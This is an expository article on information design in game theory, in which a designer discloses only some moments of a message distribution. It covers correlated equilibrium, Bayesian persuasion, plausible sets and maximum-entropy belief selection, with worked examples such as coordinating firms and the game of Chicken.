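# Information design with partial statistics: what a designer can implement by disclosing only moments of a distribution

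## Background on mediated games and Bayesian persuasion

Information design, a part of game theory, studies how a designer who controls what other people learn can influence what they do. In its standard models, those people know exactly how their information is generated. In information design with partial statistics, they do not, because the designer draws private messages from a probability distribution and publishes only some averages computed from it.

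Suppose a consultant advises two firms on which of two technical standards, A or B, to adopt. Each firm earns 1 if both adopt the same standard and 0 otherwise. The consultant sends each firm a private recommendation and publishes that each firm is told A half the time and B half the time, but doesn't disclose how the two recommendations are correlated. The published frequencies are consistent with the firms always receiving the same recommendation, never receiving the same one, or anything in between.

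A firm that hears A now has to guess what the other firm heard. If the recommendations always match, A is the right choice. If they always differ, the other firm has heard B, and following the advice guarantees a mismatch. If the firm treats the two recommendations as independent, like separate coin tosses, A and B look equally good and it has no reason to disobey. Suppose both firms assume independence and obey, while the consultant in fact always sends opposite recommendations. They mismatch every time, even though both read what the consultant published correctly. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (Giordano, 2026) works through a case of this kind in which two divisions choose a standard. The general question is which patterns of behaviour a designer can bring about by choosing both the process that generates the messages and the statistics to disclose about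 it.

The benchmark comes from the older theories of mediated games, in which a mediator coordinates several players, and Bayesian persuasion, in which a designer persuades a single decision maker. In both, the audience knows the whole process.

### Games and correlated equilibrium

A finite game has finitely many players. Each player i has a finite set of actions and a payoff function uᵢ, which assigns a number to every action profile (a list with one action per player). Player i's action is denoted aᵢ, and everyone else's actions are denoted a₋ᵢ. A best response is an action that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the player believes about the others. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions, and players randomise independently. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy, mixed or not, is a best response to the others' strategies. The game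 between the two firms has three Nash equilibria: both adopt A, both adopt B, or both toss a fair coin and match half the time.

Mixed strategies require players to randomize independently, which limits the joint distributions of actions they can produce. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates what is possible without this restriction using the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to be aggressive if the other is cautious. Top and Left are the cautious actions, and the row player's payoff comes first.

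| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two of the Nash equilibria pair one aggressive player with one cautious player. In the third, each player is cautious with probability 2/3 and earns 4⅔ on average. Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than (Bottom, Right), each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player only their own action. A row player who hears "Bottom" can infer that the column player heard "Left", so Bottom gives 7 and Top gives 6. A row player who hears "Top" knows only that the column player is equally likely to have heard "Left" or "Right", so Top gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and Bottom gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Obeying is best in both cases, and by symmetry the same holds for the column player. Each player earns 5 on average, for a total of 10, which is more than any public lottery over the Nash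 equilibria can give, because the players' payoffs total 9 in the first two equilibria and 9⅓ in the mixed one.

Call a probability distribution μ over action profiles an outcome. An outcome is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every action aᵢ that has positive probability under μ, and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all a₋ᵢ. These are the obedience inequalities. A player who hears aᵢ assigns probability μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/μ(aᵢ) to the others having heard a₋ᵢ, and the bracket is the gain from obeying instead of switching to bᵢ. Multiplying the expected gain by μ(aᵢ) clears the denominator and leaves an expression that is linear in μ.

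In Chicken, the inequalities can be solved by hand. A symmetric outcome puts probability p on (Top, Left), q on each of the two asymmetric cells and r on (Bottom, Right). A player who hears the cautious recommendation obeys if 2q ≥ p, and a player who hears the aggressive one obeys if q ≥ 2r. The best symmetric outcome for the players sets p = 1/2, q = 1/4 and r = 0, which gives each of them 5.25. If p is any higher, a player who hears "Top" becomes too confident that the other will be cautious and switches to Bottom. Playing (Top, Left) for certain would give each player 6, but it violates the first inequality, so no mediator whose distribution the players know can implement it.

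Because the inequalities are linear, the correlated equilibria of a game form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners a computer can list. Every Nash equilibrium lies in this polytope, so it is never empty, but it can be small. In a prisoner's dilemma that Aumann gives, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. If a coin toss decided who defects and who cooperates, each player would average 3. But the player told to cooperate would refuse, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In general, an action that is strictly worse than some alternative, whatever the other players do, has probability zero in every correlated equilibrium.

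### The mediator and the revelation principle

In Robert Aumann's first paper on the subject, from 1974, players observe private and possibly correlated facts about the world, rather than recommendations, and then choose their own actions. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, retell one of the paper's examples, in which a device draws X, Y or Z with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the letter was X, and player 2 learns only whether it was Z. Aumann's game had a third action for each player, but the device also works in Chicken. Suppose the row player chooses Bottom if the letter is X and Top otherwise, and the column player chooses Right if it is Z and Left otherwise. These strategies are best responses to each other, and they put probability 1/3 on each of the same three cells as before.

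A mediator could replace each informational message, such as "The letter was X", with an instruction to take the action it leads to, and play would not change. More generally, the revelation principle states that players can reach any equilibrium outcome of a system of private messages with a mediator who recommends actions and whom they obey.

Suppose a list of private messages m = (m₁, …, mₙ) is drawn from a distribution η that all players know, and each player i responds to mᵢ with an optimal action σᵢ(mᵢ). A mediator can instead draw m in secret and tell each player i only the action aᵢ = σᵢ(mᵢ). Several messages may lead to aᵢ, and the player cannot tell which of them was drawn. But aᵢ was a best response after each of those messages, so it is also a best response on average across them. Every player therefore obeys, and the distribution over action profiles is the same as in the original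 system. To find what any system of messages could achieve, it is enough to solve the obedience inequalities.

Roger Myerson proved a more general version in 1982, for players who also hold private information. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a trustworthy mediator who receives a confidential report from each person and then recommends an action to each. A plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and follow the recommendations. In the proof, as before, the mediator computes how people would have lied and disobeyed in the original institution, and recommends the resulting actions. Anyone who could gain by deceiving this mediator could already have gained by departing from their own strategy in the original equilibrium, which is impossible by the definition of equilibrium. In the mediated games considered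 here, players know one another's payoffs and have nothing to report, so only obedience matters.

The argument uses the players' knowledge of η only once. Each response is optimal given the players' belief about how the messages are distributed, and the mediator averages those responses using the distribution that actually generates the messages. The conclusion follows because the belief matches this distribution. If the two differ, the revelation principle can fail.

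Aumann's 1987 paper provides a foundation for correlated equilibrium that doesn't require a mediator. It assumes that a state of the world specifies everything players may be unsure of, including what each of them does, and that all players share a prior over states. If every player maximises expected payoff in every state, given what they know there, then the distribution of play is a correlated equilibrium. Aumann describes the proof as embarrassingly easy, and the substantive part of the result is its assumptions, above all the common prior.

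Laboratory evidence on obedience is fairly encouraging. Forges and Ray review experiments in which subjects receive recommendations from a device while playing Chicken or similar games. In one of them, John Duffy and Nick Feltovich (2010) found that subjects followed about 75% of recommendations when the device was a correlated equilibrium and 53% when it was not. The difference between these rates matters more than the rates themselves, because in a game with two actions a subject who ignores the advice will still match it some of the time. Forges and Ray note that it is hard to tell why subjects did not follow the remaining quarter of the equilibrium recommendations, since people may misjudge conditional probabilities or doubt that the other player is rational.

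### Persuading a single decision maker

With one player there is nothing to coordinate, so the designer can influence the player only through the player's uncertainty about the world. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets up the standard model. A designer and a decision maker share a prior over the possible states. The designer chooses a signal, a rule that fixes the probability of each message in each state. The decision maker sees both the signal and the resulting message, updates the prior and acts.

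The designer is committed, which means they cannot alter or suppress the message once it exists. Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that this is a strong assumption and defend it with cases in which law or procedure enforces the commitment. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its investigators registered it before enrolling anyone. In such settings the designer can choose what to investigate but has no further choice once the results arrive.

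Write π(s | ω) for the probability of message s in state ω. By Bayes' rule, the decision maker's posterior belief after message s is

P(ω | s) = prior(ω) · π(s | ω) / P(s),

where P(s) is the overall probability of the message. Multiply both sides by P(s) and add up over all messages. Since the probabilities π(s | ω) sum to 1 in each state, the right-hand side reduces to prior(ω). The posteriors, weighted by how often they arise, must therefore average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this requirement Bayes plausibility, and they prove that it is the only restriction. Given any finite collection of posteriors that averages to the prior, the signal with π(s | ω) = P(ω | s) · P(s) / prior(ω) produces it. The designer can spread beliefs out around the prior in any way, but cannot shift their average.

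Their leading example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to be right. The prior probability of guilt is 1/3, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With an investigation that settles every case, the judge convicts exactly the guilty defendants, who make up a third of the total. The prosecutor can get a higher conviction rate with a different investigation.

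The averaging requirement limits how much better the prosecutor can do. Let c be the probability of conviction. The posterior probability of guilt is at least 1/2 when the judge convicts and at least 0 when the judge acquits, so the average posterior is at least c · 1/2 + (1 − c) · 0 = c/2. This average must equal the prior, 1/3, so c/2 ≤ 1/3 and c can be at most 2/3.

A signal with two messages reaches the bound. The investigation always yields the message "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and yields "guilty" or "innocent" with equal probability for an innocent one. Out of 300 defendants, 100 are guilty, and the message "guilty" comes up for all of them and for 100 of the 200 innocent ones. A judge who sees this message puts the probability of guilt at exactly 1/2 and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 200 of the 300 defendants, 100 of them mistakenly, despite knowing exactly how the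 prosecutor designed the investigation. If the message "guilty" came up for one more innocent defendant, the judge would acquit everyone who received it. This calculation assumes that an indifferent judge convicts. If an indifferent judge acquitted, the prosecutor could still bring the conviction rate as close to 2/3 as desired.

Kamenica and Gentzkow use a prior of 0.3 and get a conviction rate of 60%. With the same threshold, the cap is 2p for any prior p below 1/2. They also show that the designer loses nothing by using only messages that recommend an action which the decision maker then takes, a counterpart to the revelation principle, and that no other form of communication between the same two people would serve the designer better, whether or not the designer can commit. The cap therefore depends on what the judge knows about the signal. Giordano's judge, who knows only some of the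 signal's statistics, convicts every time.

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris (2016) joined the theories of mediated games and Bayesian persuasion. In their Bayes correlated equilibrium, as Forges and Ray describe it, a mediator who knows the state of the world recommends an action to each player in private, and every player finds it best to obey. This reduces to the persuasion problem when there is only one player, and to Aumann's correlated equilibrium when there is only one possible state.

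### What the players know about the messages

All of these results assume that the players know the full distribution of messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow make this assumption by letting the decision maker observe the chosen signal. Aumann regards it as close to a tautology because, if one player could be unsure of another's prior, the description of a state would be incomplete, and one should split the state until it is complete. Formally, the same distribution generates the messages and serves as the belief with which players interpret them.

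Aumann considered players with different priors and found that such a theory rules out very little. In a zero-sum game worth 1 to the row player, two players with suitably different priors can each expect to win 3. In Giordano's model, by contrast, every player knows the same published moments. A moment is the expected value of some function of the messages, and the simplest kind is the frequency of a recommendation. All players use the same rule to infer a full distribution from these moments, so they share a belief, but it may differ from the distribution that generates the messages. The two firms, for example, both believe their recommendations are independent, although the consultant always sends them opposite letters.

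## What a set of disclosed averages reveals and leaves open

The consultant who advised the two firms chose which messages they could receive, how to draw them and what to publish about the draw. The designer in Giordano's model makes the same three choices. The designer first gives each player i a finite set of messages Mᵢ. A message profile m lists one message per player, and M is the set of all profiles. The designer then picks the true process η, a probability distribution over M, and a feedback structure F, a set of functions that each assign a number to every profile. For each function f in F, the designer publishes its expected value under η, the moment Σ η(m) f(m), summed over all profiles m.

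Players know which functions the moments belong to, but they don't see η. The plausible set contains every distribution q that agrees with all the published numbers:

{ q : Σ q(m) f(m) = Σ η(m) f(m) for every f in F }.

If F is empty, every distribution over M is plausible. If F contains, for each profile, the function that equals 1 at that profile and 0 elsewhere, players learn every probability, as in the standard model. Most of the interesting cases fall between these two. Ehud Lehrer introduced partially specified probabilities in 2012, for players who plan for the worst case.

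### The two firms again

Let t be the probability that both firms hear A. Since each firm hears A half the time, each row and column of the table adds up to 1/2, which determines the other three entries.

| | Firm 2 hears A | Firm 2 hears B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 hears A** | t | 1/2 − t |
| **Firm 1 hears B** | 1/2 − t | t |

Probabilities cannot be negative, so t lies between 0 and 1/2. The recommendations always match at t = 1/2 and are independent at t = 1/4. The true process, which always sends opposite letters, has t = 0.

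A firm that hears A assigns probability t/(1/2) = 2t to the other firm having also heard A, so it obeys if it believes t is at least 1/4. Its action therefore depends on how it picks a value of t, or on how it decides without picking one.

Suppose the consultant also publishes how often the two recommendations match. This frequency equals 2t, so it pins down the whole distribution. In fact, any further moment reveals either everything or nothing here. The expected value of a function f is

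t · [f(A,A) + f(B,B)] + (1/2 − t) · [f(A,B) + f(B,A)],

which changes with t unless the two brackets are equal. They are equal for the number of firms that hear A, for example. Its average is 1 whatever t is, so publishing it adds nothing.

With more than two messages, the designer can reveal some of the correlation without revealing all of it. If each firm can receive k different messages, the marginals (the frequencies of each firm's own messages) leave up to (k − 1)² dimensions of the joint distribution undetermined. That is one dimension for two messages and four for three, and a published match rate generally determines only one of the four.

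Lopsided marginals also reveal more about correlation. If each firm hears A 90% of the time, cases where either firm hears B make up at most 20% of the total, so both hear A in 80% to 90% of cases. The consultant's even split leaves the widest possible range.

### The shape of the plausible set

Each published moment gives a linear equation in the unknown probabilities q(m). Together with the requirements that probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, these equations define a convex polytope, such as the line segment from t = 0 to t = 1/2. It is convex because any mixture of two distributions that give f the same expected value also gives f that value. It contains η because η has the published moments.

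An honest designer therefore cannot exclude the true process η from the plausible set. But the published numbers don't distinguish η from the other members of the set, because the designer would have published the same numbers if any of them had been the true process.

How much a moment reveals depends on both the function and its expected value. Suppose the consultant publishes only that the recommendations never match. Then q(A,A) + q(B,B) = 0, and since neither term can be negative, both are zero. A match rate of 30% would not determine how the 30% divides between (A,A) and (B,B). A designer can exclude any number of message profiles by disclosing that a single function, equal to 1 on those profiles and 0 on all others, has an expected value of zero.

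### Why only the span matters

A player who knows the averages of two functions also knows the average of their sum and of any multiple of either. Let V be the span of F and the constant function 1, meaning all the functions one can build from them by scaling and adding. Giordano shows that the choice of F matters only because it determines V. The plausible set is the same whether the designer publishes the moments of F or of every function in V.

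For a candidate distribution q, the difference Σ q(m) f(m) − Σ η(m) f(m) is linear in f, and it is zero for the constant function because both distributions sum to 1. If it is zero for every function in F, it is also zero for every linear combination of those functions and the constant. Two feedback structures with the same span therefore produce the same plausible set, whatever the true process is. For example, publishing an average temperature in Celsius rather than Fahrenheit does not change the plausible set.

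It also follows that a finite number of moments is always enough. A function on M is a list of |M| numbers, one per profile, so V has at most |M| dimensions. The designer can keep a basis of V and discard the rest of F, even if F is infinite. Everyone already knows the average of the constant function, so |M| − 1 moments suffice.

The two firms have four message profiles. The consultant published four frequencies, but for each firm the frequency of B is 1 minus the frequency of A, so those four functions and the constant span only three dimensions. The match rate adds the fourth, so including it identifies the distribution for any process the consultant might use. Fewer moments can be enough for a particular process. For example, knowing that the recommendations never match and that firm 1 hears A half the time is enough to identify the process that always sends opposite letters.

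### What moments can express

Many ordinary statements about data are moments, as the following table illustrates for the two firms.

| Kind of statement | Function whose average the designer publishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event | 1 if the event occurs, 0 otherwise | The recommendations match 30% of the time |
| Marginals | One such function per message of each player | Each firm hears A half the time |
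| Something never happens | 1 on the excluded profiles, with average 0 | The firms never both hear B |
| Frequencies of coarse classes | One such function per class of profiles | Exactly one firm hears A in 70% of cases |
| Average of a quantity | The quantity itself | On average, 1.2 firms hear A |

Giordano notes that two existing models of limited knowledge fit this format. In Philippe Jehiel's model, players know only averages over classes of situations that they treat as analogous. In Ran Spiegler's, players know the joint distributions of some groups of variables but not the joint distribution of all the variables.

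Some statistics that look nonlinear can also be expressed as moments. Suppose the consultant publishes that, when firm 1 hears A, firm 2 also hears A 80% of the time. This is a ratio of two probabilities, but it is equivalent to saying that a function equal to 0.2 at (A,A), −0.8 at (A,B) and 0 elsewhere has an average of zero. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, call a statistic identifiable if the distributions that share a given value of it are exactly those that satisfy equations of this kind.

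The variance isn't identifiable in this sense. Suppose a number can be −1, 0 or 1. Its variance is zero if it is always −1 or if it is always 1, but an even mixture of these two distributions has a variance of 1. The distributions with zero variance therefore don't form a convex set, and no list of moments can single them out. Publishing the mean as well solves the problem. As Frongillo and Kash point out, the variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, so the mean and variance together give the same information as the mean and the average of the square, which are both moments.

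Moments also can't express independence in general. If both firms always hear A, their recommendations are technically independent, and the same is true if both always hear B. But if a coin toss decides whether both hear A or both hear B, the recommendations are perfectly correlated. Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, handles this kind of knowledge separately, by limiting the distributions that a decision maker considers before seeing any data.

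Giordano's formulation also doesn't cover inequalities, although they cause less trouble. If the consultant announced that the recommendations match at least 60% of the time, t would lie between 0.3 and 0.5, which is still a convex set. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) groups bounds on probabilities, and orderings among them, with marginals for this reason. Convexity matters because a player who picks the belief with the lowest loss needs that belief to be unique. If the only published statistic were a variance of zero, the three distributions that make the number certain would tie under any rule that treats the values symmetrically.

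### Publishing the distribution of a signal

Researchers tend to publish data with something missing, such as a table of treatments and outcomes without the patients' ages, and rarely publish a list of averages of hand-picked functions. Rosenthal (2026) models the release of incomplete data in *Identification Design*, and this kind of disclosure is equivalent to publishing moments.

Let ω stand for a complete record, such as a patient's treatment, outcome and age group, and let η be the true distribution of records in the population. A signal, as in Bayesian persuasion, turns each record into a message s with probability π(s | ω). Deleting the age column is a signal that gives the same message to all records that differ only in age. The audience knows π and observes how often each message occurs in the whole population, which is

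Σ π(s | ω) η(ω), summed over all records ω.

The overall probability of a message s is the average of π(s | ω) over ω. The published distribution of messages is therefore a feedback structure with one function of ω per message.

Rosenthal uses the kernel of the signal to describe what the published data leave hidden. The kernel is the set of changes d to the distribution of records that leave every message frequency unchanged, meaning Σ π(s | ω) d(ω) = 0 for every s. A distribution ν agrees with the published data exactly when ν − η is in the kernel. For the firms' marginals, the kernel consists of the changes that add the same amount to (A,A) and (B,B) and subtract it from (A,B) and (B,A). These changes form the one free dimension t.

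Rosenthal proves that signals are as flexible as lists of moments, even though the probabilities π(s | ω) must lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each record, while a function in F can take any values. A set D of changes is the kernel of some signal if and only if D is a linear subspace and the entries of every change in D sum to zero. Both conditions are harmless, since the difference between two probability distributions always sums to zero.

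The conditions are necessary because the kernel of a linear map is always a subspace, and because each record's message probabilities sum to 1. The second fact means that any change in the distribution of records changes the total of the message frequencies and the total of the record probabilities by the same amount, so if the message total does not change, the record total does not either.

The other direction requires a signal that reveals the chosen averages and nothing else. This is simple for one average. Suppose incomes range from $0 to $200,000 and the designer wants to reveal only the mean. The designer can report each income as "high" with probability equal to the income divided by $200,000, and as "low" otherwise. If 30% of the reports are "high", the average income is $60,000, and the audience learns nothing more about the distribution.

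For a general D, Rosenthal takes a basis w₁, …, w_ℓ of the functions whose averages stay the same under every change in D. Some of these functions may be negative, so the proof adds a constant to each and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The construction is then equivalent to a signal that, for each record, picks one of the ℓ functions at random with known probabilities and sends a "high" or "low" message for it, as in the income example. The message frequencies reveal the average of every wᵢ. Changes that sum to zero don't affect the average of a constant, so the added constants reveal nothing extra and the kernel is exactly D.

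Any feedback structure is thus equivalent to the published distribution of some signal, and noise in individual messages need not hide anything from an audience that sees the whole population. *Prior-Free Blackwell* gives an example with three states. In state 1 the signal sends message 1 or 2 with equal probability, in state 2 it sends message 2 or 3 with equal probability, and in state 3 it always sends message 3. Someone who receives message 2 can't tell whether the state is 1 or 2. But if messages 1, 2 and 3 make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the total, state 1 must have probability 20%, because only state 1 produces message 1 and it does so half the time. State 1 also accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points of message 2, so state 2 accounts for the other 20 and has probability 40%. That leaves 40% for state 3.

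Rosenthal compares this signal with one that always reveals whether the state is 1 but nothing else. Neither signal is better in every decision problem for a decision maker who receives a single message. But the noisy signal is always at least as good for one who sees the population frequencies and plans for the worst case, because its kernel contains only the zero change. In general, one signal is at least as good as another in every problem for such a decision maker if and only if its kernel lies inside the other's.

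### How moment persuasion differs

Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019), in *The Persuasion Duality*, use the term "moment persuasion" for a different problem, Bayesian persuasion in which the designer's payoff depends only on certain moments of the audience's posterior belief, usually the expected state. For example, an investor's purchases might depend only on a company's expected value. As in any Bayesian persuasion problem, the investor knows the full prior and the signal. The investor therefore holds a full posterior belief, which the moment summarises, whereas in information design with partial statistics the audience is told only the moments of the distribution.

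In moment persuasion, the designer can achieve a distribution G of posterior means if and only if G is below the prior F in the convex order. This means that the average of every convex function is no greater under G than under F. Informally, G has the same mean as the prior and is no more spread out. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (Wang, 2026) gives the standard test for a state between 0 and 1. The integral of G's cumulative distribution function from 0 to x must never exceed that of F's, and the two integrals must be equal at x = 1. This test has no direct analogue when the state has several dimensions, and the paper instead divides the state space into convex cells and compares the two distributions within each cell.

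Suppose the company's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A signal that reveals whether it exceeds 1/2 produces posterior means of 1/4 and 3/4. No signal can produce posterior means of 0 and 1 with equal probability, because their variance would be 1/4, and the variance of posterior means cannot exceed the prior variance of 1/12. Now suppose the investor has no prior, and the designer publishes only that the average value is 1/2. The plausible set then includes the distribution that puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1, as well as the one that puts all its weight on 1/2.

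## How players choose one belief among those that fit

When a firm's best action differs across the plausible distributions, the firm needs a further rule for choosing among them. The players in Giordano's model rank distributions by a loss function L, which assigns a number to every distribution over message profiles. They adopt the plausible distribution with the lowest loss, called the selected belief q.

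All players select the same q before any messages arrive. A player who then receives a message updates q by Bayes' rule and picks a best response.

### Maximum entropy and independence

The leading rule is to maximise Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The entropy of q is

H(q) = −Σ q(m) log q(m),

summed over all profiles, with 0 log 0 counted as zero. The term −log q(m) measures how surprising it would be to see m, so entropy is the average surprise. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The corresponding loss is −H. The physicist Edwin Jaynes championed the rule as a general method of inference, on the grounds that anyone who picks a less uncertain distribution is assuming something the data do not support.

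When each firm hears A half the time, the only unknown is the probability t that both hear A. The entropy is 1 bit at t = 0 and at t = 1/2, where only two of the four profiles occur. It peaks at 2 bits at t = 1/4, where all four are equally likely. The firms choose the belief with the highest entropy, so they treat their recommendations as independent.

The same happens with any published marginals. Let p₁ and p₂ be the marginals, and for any joint distribution q that has them, define

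D = Σ q(m₁, m₂) log [ q(m₁, m₂) / (p₁(m₁) p₂(m₂)) ].

Splitting up the logarithm gives D = H(p₁) + H(p₂) − H(q). The published marginals fix the first two terms, so q has the highest entropy where D is lowest. With natural logarithms, log x is at most x − 1, and therefore

−D = Σ q log (p₁p₂/q) ≤ Σ (p₁p₂ − q) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over profiles with positive probability under q. So D is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p₁p₂, the product of the marginals. Economists use the term correlation neglect for the habit of treating related pieces of information as independent, which experiments have documented.

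A firm selects q before it hears its message so that its beliefs after different messages are consistent. If each firm hears A 90% of the time, the selected q puts probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on both hearing A, and a firm assigns probability 0.9 to the other having heard A whatever it hears itself. Suppose a firm instead waited for its message and then maximised the entropy of its belief about the other firm. The marginals restrict t, the probability that both hear A, to between 0.8 and 0.9. After hearing A, the firm could assign any probability from 8/9 to 1 to the other having heard A, and it would pick 8/9, the value closest to 1/2. After hearing B, it could assign any probability and would pick 1/2. The first choice requires t = 0.8 and the second requires t = 0.85, so the two beliefs come from different distributions.

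### Insufficient reason

If the designer publishes only which message profiles never occur, and k profiles remain possible, the entropy maximiser gives each of them probability 1/k. This is the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to cases that one has no grounds to tell apart. The argument is the same as before, except that the uniform distribution replaces the product in the definition of D, so D = log k − H(q), which is zero only when q is uniform.

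The result holds for any loss that ignores the labels of profiles and has a unique minimum on the plausible set, not just for entropy. Swapping the probabilities of two possible profiles in the minimizing distribution produces another plausible distribution with the same loss. Because the minimizer is unique, the swap cannot have changed it, so the two probabilities were already equal.

Giordano extends this argument to designers who publish only the probabilities of several disjoint events. Players then spread each probability evenly over the profiles in its event. If the consultant publishes only that the recommendations match 30% of the time, the firms assign 15% to each of the two matching profiles and 35% to each of the other two.

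In Chicken, suppose the mediator publishes only that the players never hear "Bottom" and "Right" together. Both players then believe that the other three cells are equally likely, which is the distribution in Aumann's example, so both obey. They believe this regardless of how the mediator actually chooses among those cells.

### What the loss has to satisfy

Giordano's results cover a whole class of losses. Apart from continuity and a technical requirement of differentiability, a loss must have three properties.

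The first is strict convexity, which means the loss at a mixture of two distributions is lower than the same mixture of their losses. This makes the selected belief unique, because if two plausible distributions tied for the lowest loss, their average would also be plausible and have a lower loss.

The second is symmetry. Relabelling the message profiles must leave the loss unchanged, and the swapping argument then delivers insufficient reason.

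The third is steepness. If a belief gives a profile probability zero, moving probability to it from a profile with positive probability must initially make the loss fall at an infinite rate. Shannon entropy has this property because the derivative of x log x is log x + 1 (in natural logarithms), which goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero.

Steepness ensures that players never rule out anything that the published moments leave open. Suppose the selected belief q gives probability zero to a profile m, while some plausible distribution r gives it positive probability. Mixing q with a small share ε of r gives another plausible distribution, because the plausible set is convex. The mixture moves ε · r(m) of probability onto m, which lowers the loss at a rate that grows without bound as ε approaches zero. The rest of the change can raise the loss only at a finite rate, because the loss is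 convex and bounded. For a small enough ε, the mixture therefore has a lower loss than q, which contradicts the choice of q.

The true process is always plausible, so the selected belief gives positive probability to every profile that occurs. Giordano calls this a grain of truth. It guarantees that players can apply Bayes' rule to every message they receive, but the belief can still be inaccurate because these probabilities can be tiny.

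A simple way to satisfy all three conditions is to sum g(q(m)) over the profiles, where g is a strictly convex function whose slope goes to minus infinity at zero. Shannon entropy uses g(x) = x log x. Tsallis entropy of order α uses g(x) = −x^α, which meets these requirements when α is between 0 and 1. Rényi entropy of the same order is an increasing function of Tsallis entropy, so it selects the same beliefs.

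Squared distance to the uniform distribution is convex and symmetric, but it isn't steep. With N profiles, it equals Σ q(m)² − 1/N. The derivative of x² is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, so moving probability onto an excluded profile lowers the loss at a finite rate at best, and the resulting changes in other profiles' probabilities can raise it by more. They do when each firm hears A 90% of the time. The marginals then allow both firms to hear B in up to 10% of cases. The following table compares what three rules select.

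| Rule | Both hear A | Both hear B | A firm that hears B assigns to the other having heard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 81% | 1% | 10% |
| Tsallis entropy, α = 1/2 | 82.6% | 2.6% | 26% |
| Squared distance | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Under squared distance, loss is lowest at t = 0.8, where the firms never both hear B. Raising t above 0.8 moves probability from the two mismatched profiles to (A,A) and (B,B), which increases the sum of squares because (A,A) is already so large. If the consultant in fact always sends matching letters, a firm that hears B is certain that the other heard A and is wrong every time.

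The table also shows that correlation neglect is specific to Shannon entropy. Under the Tsallis rule, the firms believe there is a positive correlation, although the designer disclosed nothing about correlation. The two rules give the same belief when each firm hears A half the time, because the uniform distribution is then plausible and every symmetric, strictly convex loss selects it.

### Arguments for maximising entropy

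John Shore and Rodney Johnson argued for maximum entropy from axioms in 1980. They required a rule of inference to give a unique answer that does not depend on how one labels the cases. The answer must also be the same whether one analyses a self-contained group of cases separately or as part of the whole, and whether one analyses two separate systems, each with its own data, one at a time or together. They concluded that only maximizing Shannon entropy satisfies these axioms.

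The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink later found a gap in the proof. As *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) explains, Shore and Johnson assumed that someone with separate information about two systems would infer a joint distribution that is the product of the two, even if nothing guaranteed that the systems were independent. The original axiom requires only that the joint analysis give each system the same marginal distribution as the separate analysis would. Uffink's theorem, which *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) restates, says that the axioms allow maximising

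(Σ q(m)^α)^(1/(1−α))

for any α above zero, with Shannon entropy as the limiting case α = 1. The ensuing debate was long, and *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) sides with Uffink's reading of the original axioms.

For orders below 1, this family selects the same beliefs as the Tsallis and Rényi rules in Giordano's class. But it also includes α = 2, which is equivalent to minimising squared distance, so the axioms permit a rule that excludes events the data allow. Singling out Shannon entropy requires the further assumption that separate information implies independence. That assumption is very close to correlation neglect itself, so the axioms are a weak defence of it.

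A different argument comes from forecasting. Suppose a forecaster announces a distribution r and incurs a penalty of −log r(m) when profile m occurs. This logarithmic score is proper, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true distribution minimises the expected penalty by announcing it. Now suppose the forecaster knows only the published moments and wants to minimise the worst-case expected penalty. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that the best announcement is the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the moments.

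Their short proof uses the fact that, under mild conditions, the entropy maximiser has the form

q(m) = exp(a₀ + a₁f₁(m) + … + aₖfₖ(m)),

where f₁ to fₖ are the functions whose averages the designer disclosed. The penalty −log q(m) is then a constant plus a weighted sum of those functions, so its expected value depends only on the published moments. A forecaster who announces q therefore expects the same penalty, H(q), under every plausible distribution. A forecaster who announces any other r expects a penalty above H(q) if the true distribution happens to be q, because the score is proper. The worst case for r is thus worse than the worst case for q.

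One can also read the penalty as the length of a code. Suppose a clerk records each pair of recommendations in binary digits and knows only that each firm hears A half the time. If the clerk treats the four pairs as equally likely and gives them codes of equal length, each pair takes two digits whatever the consultant does. A clerk who expects matches might instead write (A,A) as 0, (B,B) as 10 and the mismatched pairs as 110 and 111. This code uses half a digit less per pair on average if the recommendations always match, but one digit more for every pair if they never do.

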